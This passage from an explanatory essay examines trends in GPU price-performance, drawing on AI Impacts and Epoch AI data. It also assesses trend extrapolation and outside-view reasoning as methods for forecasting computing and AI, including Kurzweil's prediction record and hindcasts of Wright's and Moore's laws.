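Two years later, AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* looked at recent prices and found much slower progress, with a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years. The older data were too noisy to show the recent rate. Grace (2017) explained that a trend covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude is still visible when each point is only accurate to within three orders of magnitude, but that this much noise would hide a few years of recent change.

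The group therefore concentrated on graphics processing units (GPUs), the cheapest source of computation. GPUs are chips designed to draw images by doing many calculations in parallel, and AI developers use them to train models. Manufacturers' peak speeds and scores on Passmark, a benchmarking site, gave similar rates. However, AI Impacts saw no slowdown during 2011–2017, and the long-run figures came from other machines and benchmarks, so some of the apparent slowdown may be due to the change in what was measured.

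AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that how fast the price falls depends heavily on the type of operation. It estimated that the price would fall tenfold in 17 years for operations on 32-bit numbers, 10 years for operations on 16-bit numbers, and 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Neural networks consist largely of these multiply-adds.

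Space on a chip is limited, so circuits for one type of operation leave less room for others. Designers were giving more of that space to the operations AI developers wanted, and AI Impacts suggests that the faster rates may reflect chip designs catching up with this demand more than fundamental progress. The estimates also depended on the type of price, with the cost of 32-bit computing falling tenfold every 12.5 years at launch prices and every 17 years at the prices retailers and resellers later charged.

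In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu used a larger sample for Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. They merged two existing data sets into one of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and compared the GPUs by 32-bit speed. They left out earlier GPUs, which were not built for general calculation. They also discarded the 16-bit speeds of 20 GPUs as apparent mistakes, because those speeds were about 60 times slower than the 32-bit speeds. Across the whole sample, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

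Computing per dollar doubled faster, every 2.07 years, among the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used. But the confidence interval for this group is 1.54 to 3.13 years, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that laboratories had simply started buying better GPUs. They considered 2.5 years more reliable, the same figure Ajeya Cotra had assumed in her 2020 AI forecast.

| Study | Published | What it measured | Period | Doubling time |
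|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2017 | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | 2011–2017 | 3–5 years |
| AI Impacts | 2020 | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | 2011–2020 | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts | 2020 | Cheapest GPUs, 16-bit | 2015–2020 | 3.0 years |
| AI Impacts | 2020 | Cheapest GPUs, 16-bit multiply-adds | 2015–2020 | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | All GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | GPUs used for AI, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.1 years |
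| Epoch AI | 2022 | Best-value GPU each month, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 3.0 years |

Epoch AI's next estimates were similar. Its *2023 Impact Report* gives doubling times of 2.1 years for AI GPUs and 2.5 years for GPUs in general. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, October 2024) gives a rate equivalent to doubling every 2.6 years.

A trend in 32-bit speed omits a large gain for AI developers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits built to multiply blocks of numbers, made chips about ten times faster. Spread over a decade, a tenfold gain adds 0.1 OOM a year to the trend, which would almost double a growth rate of 0.12. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, notes that common formats have already shrunk from 32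 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower.

### What AI chip buyers got for a dollar from 2023 to 2025

All of these studies count a GPU that sold a million units the same as one that hardly sold. In 2026 Epoch AI published a measure that weights chips by how much buyers spent on them. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of the chips sold by their total price:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

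Performance here is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000 trillion, and so does one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying by the number of bits removes most of the gain from switching to a lower-precision format. A chip whose speed more than doubles when the number of bits is halved still scores higher at the lower precision.

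The series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon over the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025. Average performance rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, in constant 2025 dollars. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the data and got growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means a doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives growth of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year for performance per dollar, less than half of the 0.40 it gives for total newly sold computing power.

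Growth was very uneven. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's data on individual chips, shows computing per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, which is set to 1. The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Blackwell is the generation that followed.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
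| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q3 | 11.9 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, and it hardly rose in the last quarter of 2025. The H100's estimated price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raised its performance per dollar by only about 25% after adjusting for inflation. Almost all the rest of the gain came from new chip models. Some researchers see a similar step-and-wait pattern in storage.

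A growth rate fitted to one large step depends heavily on when the step occurs. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. Epoch AI calculated the interval of 36% to 66% by resampling the 12 quarters. This interval is probably too narrow, because neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips and most of the growth came from a single change of chip generation.

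A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the 49% figure. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as powerful. It therefore offers about 37 times the performance per dollar, an increase of about 49% a year over nine years, though the comparison uses only two chips.

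### How margins, peak speeds and prices affect the estimate

Nvidia's prices include a high profit margin, so performance per dollar depends on competition between chipmakers as well as on technology. Epoch AI estimates that components for AI chips from four leading designers cost roughly $53 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion that year on the chips in the price-performance series. The two totals do not cover exactly the same chips, but components appear to account for little more than a quarter of what buyers pay. If competition cut prices to twice the cost of components, performance per dollar would nearly double without any technical progress. This gain could happen only once, and a rise in margins would lower performance per dollar.

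Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips differently, using what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, because both design chips mainly for their own data centres. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in the data, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times. Someone who rents these chips also pays Google's or Amazon's margin, which the figures leave out. Together the two chips accounted for only about 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and removing them would lower that quarter's average by about 6%.

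In-house chips may have a larger effect on the figures for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled between the second and third quarters. If spending moves from Nvidia to TPUs, measured performance per dollar will rise even if neither company's chips improve.

Export rules also affect the average. Nvidia's H20, sold in China, offered about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar and accounted for 11% of spending in early 2025. Without it, the average for that quarter would have been about 9% higher. The United States then restricted the H20, and its sales had almost stopped by the third quarter, so part of that year's improvement came from a change in trade policy.

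Peak speed is a fair basis for a growth rate only if programs always reach about the same fraction of it, and they may not. Epoch AI found in 2023 that chips' memory capacity and bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, had doubled only every four years, while speed had doubled every 2.3. A program that spends its time waiting for data gains little from faster arithmetic. For AI agents, however, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps, later Epoch AI figures suggest that peak speed understated the improvement. In November 2026 it published an index that takes account of memory and the connections between chips, and reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power.

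The 49% and the 30% a year reported in 2024 measure different things, so the higher figure does not mean that progress has sped up. The 30% describes leading AI chips at release, regardless of sales, while the 49% describes the average dollar spent over three years that happened to include the switch to Blackwell. Even within a single source, the choice of chips and number formats can affect the result just as much. Epoch AI gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which implies a fivefold gain in six years, yet it calculates that the H100 of 2022 did 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016. The H100's support for lower-precision formats probably explains much of the difference.

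Another Epoch AI series is based on the cost of a whole Nvidia server with eight GPUs, including the connections between them, divided by eight. The 2026 measure covers only the card or module that holds the chip. If servers and networks get cheaper more slowly than chips, as the rest of the Dell did in Nordhaus's example, a developer's computing per dollar will grow more slowly than the 2026 measure.

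The two series also adjust for inflation differently. The server series uses a producer price index for the data industry, and the 2026 measure uses consumer prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses consumer prices, on the grounds that they show what else the money could have bought. The adjustment makes a small difference over three years. Without it, growth is 45% a year, which is the right rate for a forecast that starts from a budget in dollars not adjusted for inflation.

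Memory prices in 2026 could change the trend, because high-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, and reports that demand from AI had already raised memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles that year. In December 2025 an executive at the memory maker Micron called the gap between supply and demand the most significant in 25 years.

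Epoch AI still gave the 49% rate in November 2026, but the sales data behind it end in 2025, so it would not yet reflect a later rise in chip prices. The method would also be slow to reflect a shortage, because it uses a single price throughout the series for every chip except the H100 and the closely related H200. If a shortage made an existing Blackwell chip more expensive, its performance per dollar would stay the same in the data until Epoch AI revised the price.

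## Grouping computing trends to predict the future

Disk density, fibre capacity and energy efficiency all grew exponentially for long periods and then slowed, so a forecaster who relies on a single trend may pick one that is about to slow. Treating the trends as a group seems safer. If many parts of computing have grown exponentially through several changes of technology, then computing as a whole will probably keep growing, even if progress in disks or transistors slows.

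Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, describe this reasoning in a survey of the methods people use to predict AI. It has three premises:

1. Many measures of computing, such as transistors per chip, disk capacity, network capacity and camera pixels per dollar, have grown exponentially.
2. These measures are examples of one underlying trend.
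3. The trend will continue.

Forecasters who group computing trends together conclude that computing will keep growing exponentially. Some include AI in the group and conclude that it will improve exponentially too. Computing could grow this way without AI doing the same, because a faster computer does not necessarily run a more capable program. Forecasters now apply the same kind of extrapolation to the time horizon measured by METR, a group that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

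Armstrong and colleagues write that Moore's law and its analogues are "backed up strongly by the data". They cite two works, Moore's 1965 article and Walter's 2005 profile of Kryder, both too old to show how the trends stood in 2014. Disk density, the trend Walter's profile covers, was by then growing at only about 7% a year.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not give a growth rate. Fibre capacity doubled every nine months at its fastest, while disk density took nine and a half years to double after 2012. Over five years, the first rate multiplies a quantity by about 100 and the second by 1.4. A forecaster who knows only that a quantity follows an exponential computing trend could expect either rate.

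### Non-causal models and the outside view

The argument combines two methods that Armstrong and colleagues treat separately. With a non-causal model, a forecaster extends a pattern without explaining what produces it. Moore's law is Armstrong and colleagues' main example. With an outside view, a forecaster groups several cases into one class and expects a new case to behave as they did. Both methods differ from a causal model, in which the forecaster works out the result from facts about the situation, as disk engineers did when they calculated how small a magnetic grain could get before heat flipped its magnetization.

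Forecasting transistor counts to 2030 requires only past counts, and the forecast fails if growth slows. Predicting AI from transistors, disks and cameras also requires a reason to think AI resembles them. Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters rarely give a reason beyond general similarity, and that many use the outside view without saying so.

The outside view has worked well in some settings. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped write a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making, which his team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman asked a colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The teams the colleague recalled were all doing nearly the same job, whereas a disk and a camera have much less in common.

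### Would the trend survive a different history?

Forecasters can test a causal model by checking its assumptions, but a non-causal model states no causes to check. In a 2012 online post, *Non-causal models*, Armstrong proposed what he calls a counterfactual resiliency test for such models. The forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and checks whether the model would still have been right. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, say the forecaster may change anything in this imagined history that the model ignores.

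A model can fail in two ways. A change in history might alter the outcome but not the model's inputs or prediction, or it might alter the inputs and prediction but not the outcome. Armstrong's example is a model in which the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. If an asteroid had hit the English Channel, the theses would still have existed, but the West would not have dominated. If the church had burned a Luther-like figure in 1217, history might have gone on much as it did, but the model would have predicted Western dominance three centuries too early.

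The person making the claim could reply that they meant a Luther in a literate society with printing presses, but they would then be adding causes that the original claim did not name. Armstrong and Sotala say the test is meant to find where people disagree, and a model that fails it may only need its assumptions written down.

Armstrong applied the test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who treats the development of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of jumps in the rate of growth. From the intervals between the jumps and the growth rates that followed them, Hanson infers another jump about three centuries after the industrial revolution. The economy would then double every week or two. Hanson thinks this would require machines that can be copied and can do the work of people, either AI or emulations (software copies of human brains).

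It seems that the dates in Hanson's series could easily have been different. A harsher climate could have delayed farming, and better crops or more animals suitable for domestication could have brought it forward. Armstrong suggests that the ancient Greeks might have started an industrial revolution. Emulations might also have arrived earlier, in the 1960s or 1970s, if humans had descended from a hibernating species, because their brains might then have been easy to preserve and slice for scanning. That would not have affected the dates of farming or industry, so Hanson's prediction would have stayed the same.

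These verdicts depend on the tester's view of history, and readers of the post disputed some of them. One argued that Greece already had steam engines and mathematicians, so an industrial revolution must have needed something else. Another pointed out that people had hunted for a couple of million years and then invented farming separately in at least seven places within a few thousand years, which suggests that the date was less accidental than Armstrong assumed. Others attributed the timing to the end of the last glacial period. If they are right, the date of farming depended on the climate, which Hanson's model leaves out.

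Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns treats the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing power as one accelerating process that leads to an explosion of growth this century. Armstrong and colleagues class it as a causal model because Kurzweil offers it as an explanation. But asteroid impacts, nearby gamma-ray bursts or a worse Black Death could have changed its timeline by centuries to billions of years, so accepting the law means rejecting much of what biologists, astronomers and historians believe about such accidents. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed it, and they conclude that it is best read as a literary device.

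They judge Moore's law much more resilient. Armstrong imagined that silicon was scarce, that Intel went bankrupt early, that nobody discovered photolithography (the use of light to print circuits), and that nobody thought of some important use of computers. None of these changes would clearly have stopped the growth. To Armstrong and Sotala, the law seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. The Soviet Union offers a partial test of whether a market economy is needed. Armstrong and colleagues say it is disputed whether Soviet computers followed Moore's law, but more certain that Russian computers fell far behind Western ones.

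Moore's law may pass the test partly because people do not understand it well. Armstrong admits that a trivial change could conceivably have derailed the law, and that nobody knows which change. The 2014 paper counts the lack of agreement about causes as a reason it is hard to imagine the law failing. But someone who does not know what drives a trend cannot know what to imagine removing, so any poorly understood trend will seem resilient.

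Kryder's law shows the problem, because its causes are well known. Armstrong and colleagues include it among the trends they call resilient, yet disk density fell far behind its forecast when a single recording method, HAMR, arrived ten years late. The rate of Moore's law also depended on chance. If radiation had not ruined Intel's CCD memories, transistor counts around 1980 might have been several times higher. Moore's law passes the test if it means that chips keep improving, but does much less well if it means that transistor counts double at a fixed interval.

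### From relays to chips

Armstrong and colleagues also argue that Moore's law has survived changes of technology, "from transistors to GPUs". This example does not work, because GPUs are themselves made of transistors. GPUs differ from older processors in their design, which lets them do many calculations at once instead of mostly one after another.

The change of design is still useful evidence, because it shows that one version of the trend can end while the version that matters most to buyers continues. In a 2013 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser notes that growth in the speed of a single stream of calculations broke down in 2004, but computation per dollar kept growing as the industry turned to parallel processors.

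Kurzweil's curve of calculations per second per $1,000 is a better example of a change in the underlying technology. The 2012 version covers 1900 to 2010 and includes machines built from electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then chips, which work in physically different ways. Nordhaus's figures support the part of the curve after 1945, when computing per dollar grew fast through each change of device, but not the earlier part.

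The evidence for continuity therefore comes from three changes of technology, from relays to valves, valves to transistors, and transistors to chips. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much three successes are worth. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

which is 4/5, or 80%, for three out of three. The rule assumes that the next change will be like the earlier ones, and no formula can establish that. The curve also measures price-performance rather than Moore's law, which cannot have survived a change that took place before chips existed.

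### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil has long made public predictions based on these trends. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of technological change because technology businesses often fail through bad timing, releasing a product after the opportunity has passed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

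To check the predictions for 2009, Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order and stopped when they chose. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, since 2009 was plainly chosen as a round ten years from publication. Of their 531 assessments, 146 were "true" and 82 "weakly true", a total of 228, or about 43% (the paper gives 42% because it adds the rounded shares).

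These are percentages of assessments, not of statements. One volunteer assessed all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the assessments. This seems to have made little difference, because averaging each volunteer's assessments first changes the results by only about one percentage point.

Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned scored him far higher, at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, or 94% and 86%. The totals differ from 172 because the reviewers divided the predictions differently, which can affect the score. If two parts of a three-part prediction come true, an assessor who scores each part separately gives two-thirds, while one who requires the whole prediction to be right gives nothing. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an online post about the results, suggests other reasons for the gap. Assessors may have misunderstood unclear predictions, and a misread prediction is more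 likely to look false than true. The commenter adds that assessors differ in how charitably they read vague predictions.

In a follow-up exercise, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements to test the predictions for 2019. The 2019 figures below come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
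| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the 2009 result impressive because many of the predictions were specific, and they take it as support for Kurzweil's model of continuing exponential trends in computer technology. The data don't fully justify that conclusion, because nobody measured how well an informed person in 1999 would have done by assuming only that computers would get smaller and cheaper. Many of the predictions also concern products and habits, which depend on what people want as well as on what hardware can do.

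The 2019 results show that such predictions depend only loosely on the hardware trend. The share of Kurzweil's predictions judged true or weakly true fell from 42% to 24%, even though computing per dollar kept growing throughout the decade, with the price-performance of GPUs doubling about every two and a half years. Several of the failed predictions were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that could fool people into thinking the caller was in the room. A direct test of the trend would compare Kurzweil's forecasts of speed and price with measured values.

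The gap between Kurzweil's scores and the volunteers' led Armstrong and colleagues to recommend paying more attention to his model than to his judgement. They generally prefer models to expert opinion, partly because of a finding that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions of when AI will arrive. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) shows that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The column that Armstrong and Sotala took to identify experts recorded how each prediction was made, and some people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error. The error does not affect the scores for the 2009 predictions or the wider research on expert judgement that the two papers cite.

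### From computing power to AI ability

Applying the argument to AI also assumes that AI systems improve as steadily as the hardware. Armstrong and Sotala describe a common type of forecast as "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster estimates how much computation the brain does, finds the year computers will match it, and expects AI to arrive then. This assumes that AI needs only steady work and money, which Armstrong and Sotala call grind. If it also needs new ideas, or insight, the date becomes much harder to predict.

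Muehlhauser illustrates the difficulty with a story about the mathematician David Hilbert. In the early 1920s Hilbert told an audience that they would probably all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that a certain number built from the square root of two is transcendental. The transcendence proof came a few years later, and the proof of Fermat's last theorem came in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013.

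In 2013 Muehlhauser knew of no software trend, except possibly chess, that had been as steady over several decades as Moore's law. Chess programs had improved regularly for about twenty years by 1989. David Levy asked 43 participants in that year's world computer chess championship when a program would beat the human world champion. One gave the correct year, 1997. Thirteen named an earlier year, 28 named a later one (eleven of them 2010 or after), and one answered "never". Kurzweil predicted the year almost exactly, just by extending the trend.

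The chess forecast worked because players already had a rating scale and beating the champion corresponded to a known point on it. For a forecast of AI, Muehlhauser likewise requires that progress on the measure be predictable and that a given score reliably imply that AI has arrived. METR's time horizon comes closer to meeting the first requirement than any measure available in 2013. It is harder to say which time horizon would show that an AI system could do a person's whole job, since jobs include work unlike the tasks in the test.

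Better software can also make hardware trends a poor guide. Muehlhauser cites a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Of this roughly 43-million-fold speed-up, faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. A forecaster who had looked only at hardware would have expected the problem to take about a month in 2003.

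### Hanson and Yudkowsky on choosing a class

People usually choose a reference class after they have seen how its members behaved, and this can bias the answer. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded MIRI, argued about this on a mailing list in October 2005. Yudkowsky claimed that no past event resembled the arrival of AI closely enough to support an outside view. He said a valid outside view needs data that are close to independent draws from a single distribution.

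Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't need such a strict condition. Someone could collect past predictions of events that were called unprecedented, then count how often the events happened and how long they took. A regression could include other features of the predictions. Hanson accepted that this method could be biased, as could any other method.

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that Hanson already had a good idea of what data his class would contain when he chose it. Yudkowsky asked why the class shouldn't be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a list of the cases in Hanson's class, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted and would tend to remember the cases that suited their thesis. Yudkowsky considered an outside view valid when a forecaster can look up what happened the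 last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

The same criticism applies to computing trends. Someone who lists transistors, disks, networks and cameras has chosen four measures already known for fast growth. Adding the speed of a single stream of calculations, whose rapid growth ended in 2004, would make the class look less reliable.

One remedy is to define the class without mentioning growth. Koh and Magee did this by starting from what information technology does for its users. The exponential growth they found is therefore good evidence that computing has grown exponentially for a long time, although more slowly than the best-known laws imply.

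The remedy is less useful for AI. Yudkowsky later suggested that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not call it an outside view. A forecast of next year's computing per dollar easily qualifies as an outside view, since it adds one more point to an existing series. A forecast of AI ability probably does not, because engineers can measure a physical quantity for disks, fibres and chips but not for AI ability. Yudkowsky and Hanson continued to argue at book length about how to forecast AI, and neither persuaded the other.

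### Survivors and shared causes

A trend usually gets a name because it has been unusually fast or steady, so the named laws are a biased sample of computing trends. Consistent with this, growth later fell below the rates of Kryder's, Butters' and Koomey's laws, though Nielsen's law roughly held. When people select trends at their peak, some later slowdown is likely even if the underlying technology hasn't changed.

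Koh and Magee did not choose their series for fast growth, which also answers part of this objection. Nordhaus collected data on every kind of calculating machine he could find. The bias therefore affects how fast we should expect growth to be more than whether we should expect it. A forecaster can allow for the bias by using the long-run average growth rate of a broad measure instead of the fastest rate of a famous one.

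The trends are also not independent. Transistor counts, processor speed and energy efficiency all increased partly because transistors shrank, and growth in speed and efficiency slowed together when Dennard scaling ended. Trends with a shared cause provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trends.

A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of the difference. If n measurements have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as reliable as that of

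n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. Ten trends with a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent trends. Even at a correlation of 0.2, ten trends are worth fewer than four.

A defender of the grouping can reply that the trends form a class because they share a cause. If demand for computing and money for research drive all of them, the next technology should benefit too. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the forecast a causal one. The forecaster now has to show that the cause will last, and counting more trends does not help with that.

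### Several methods under one name

Calling the grouping argument an outside view can make it seem better supported than it is. The term originally meant reference class forecasting, which predicts a case from the statistics of similar cases. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use it for many unrelated methods, including extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of current uses involve a reference class. He also found that people describe Ajeya Cotra's AI forecast as both an outside view and its opposite, an inside view.

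The evidence for the outside view is about reference classes. AI Impacts reports that in a forecasting tournament, trained participants recorded which parts of their training they used for each prediction, and predictions that used comparison classes tended to be more accurate. This is only a correlation, and it comes from questions about world events that were mostly settled within a year or so. It offers little support for extending an exponential curve for twenty years, or for reasoning by analogy from disks to AI.

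Kokotajlo wants people to name the forecasting method they are using, so that others can judge it by its own record. He does not object to any of the methods. In his terms, projecting computing per dollar is trend extrapolation, grouping the computing laws is reference class forecasting with a small and loosely defined class, and adding AI to the group is an analogy.

Muehlhauser instead takes arguments over the right reference class as a reason to use several at once. Forecasters would weight each class by its relevance, combine the results, and then adjust for what they know about how the particular case works. People already do this when they choose a restaurant by weighing online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own taste in food. He also recommends saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that other classes are available.

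A forecaster might combine three views of how much computing per dollar will grow over the next ten years. In Epoch AI's recent data on AI chips, it doubled every 1.7 years, which would give a factor of about 59. In the longer record of GPUs, it doubled every 2.5 years, which would give a factor of 16. If progress slows as it has for other hardware, and the doubling time rises to five years, the factor would be 4. With equal weights, averaging the growth rates gives a factor of about 16, while averaging the three factors gives 26. The forecast thus depends even on the method of averaging, and the range from 4 to 59 is more informative than either average.

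Choosing the weights leaves room for the same bias as choosing a class. A forecaster can limit this bias by fixing the classes and weights before calculating what they imply. Combining views also doesn't remove an error that all of them share. The three views above all assume that chipmakers can keep improving chips for another ten years, so averaging them doesn't account for the chance that improvement will end sooner.

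## How accurate trend extrapolation has been

Kryder's forecasts of disk density were slightly too low for the first four years and about ten times too high after fourteen. Forecasters can't judge what error to expect from their next extrapolation using a few cases like this, because people tend to remember the striking ones. A fair test must cover many technologies and use a forecasting rule fixed before the results are known.

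Researchers test the accuracy of trend extrapolation by hindcasting. They take a technology's price history, hide everything after a certain year, fit a curve to the earlier years and extend it into the hidden ones. They then move the cut-off by a year and repeat, so one long series can supply hundreds of forecasts. They measure the gap between forecast and recorded prices on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of twice the true price counts the same as a forecast of half.

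### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used hindcasting to compare six formulas for how costs fall. Their data cover 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, solar panels, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of prices and production for each. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost per unit.

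One formula generalises Moore's law, so that the cost of any technology falls by the same percentage every year:

y = B × e^(−mt)

Here y is the cost, t the time in years, m the rate of decline and B a constant. Another formula is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. It makes cost depend on x, the total number of units produced so far:

y = B × x^(−w)

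Each doubling of cumulative production, x, multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling makes a panel about 23% cheaper. The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which manufacturers find cheaper methods as they make more units. In the generalised Moore's law, costs instead fall with time, regardless of how much manufacturers produce.

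| Formula | What cost depends on | Result in hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall, by a small margin |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
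| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

The two formulas that combine explanations did poorly. Nordhaus's formula fitted the known years well but predicted the hidden ones so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. This is a sign of overfitting. An additional adjustable term lets a curve follow chance variations in the data, which don't repeat.

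They report that errors grow by about 2.5% a year, but this figure refers to the square root of the logarithmic error, which starts at about 0.17 and rises by about 0.025 for each additional year of forecast. With logarithms to base 10, a typical forecast is therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

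### Why Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tie

Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws can be hard to tell apart. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g:

x = A × e^(gt)

Substituting this into Wright's law gives

y = B × (A × e^(gt))^(−w) = (B × A^(−w)) × e^(−wgt)

The part in brackets before the last exponential is a constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate m = wg, which is the generalised Moore's law. Cumulative production grows exponentially if annual production has done so for a long time, because the two then grow at the same rate.

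Researchers can measure m, g and w separately and check whether w equals m/g. The table uses Lafond and colleagues' estimates, with m and g as continuous yearly rates.

| Technology | m | g | m/g | w, fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Hard disks | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
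| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is worst for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose cumulative production also grew least steadily. For most technologies, large swings in yearly output barely affect the cumulative total, because one year is a small share of decades of production. For example, the yearly growth of magnesium output had a standard deviation of 0.63 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.21 for the growth of cumulative output.

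Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law again on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Even with this advantage, it did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too.

The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. If transistor makers had held annual output constant for ten years, cumulative output would have grown about 6.8-fold, given the rates in the table. The cost of a transistor would have fallen about 5-fold under Wright's law and about 145-fold under Moore's law, as in any other decade.

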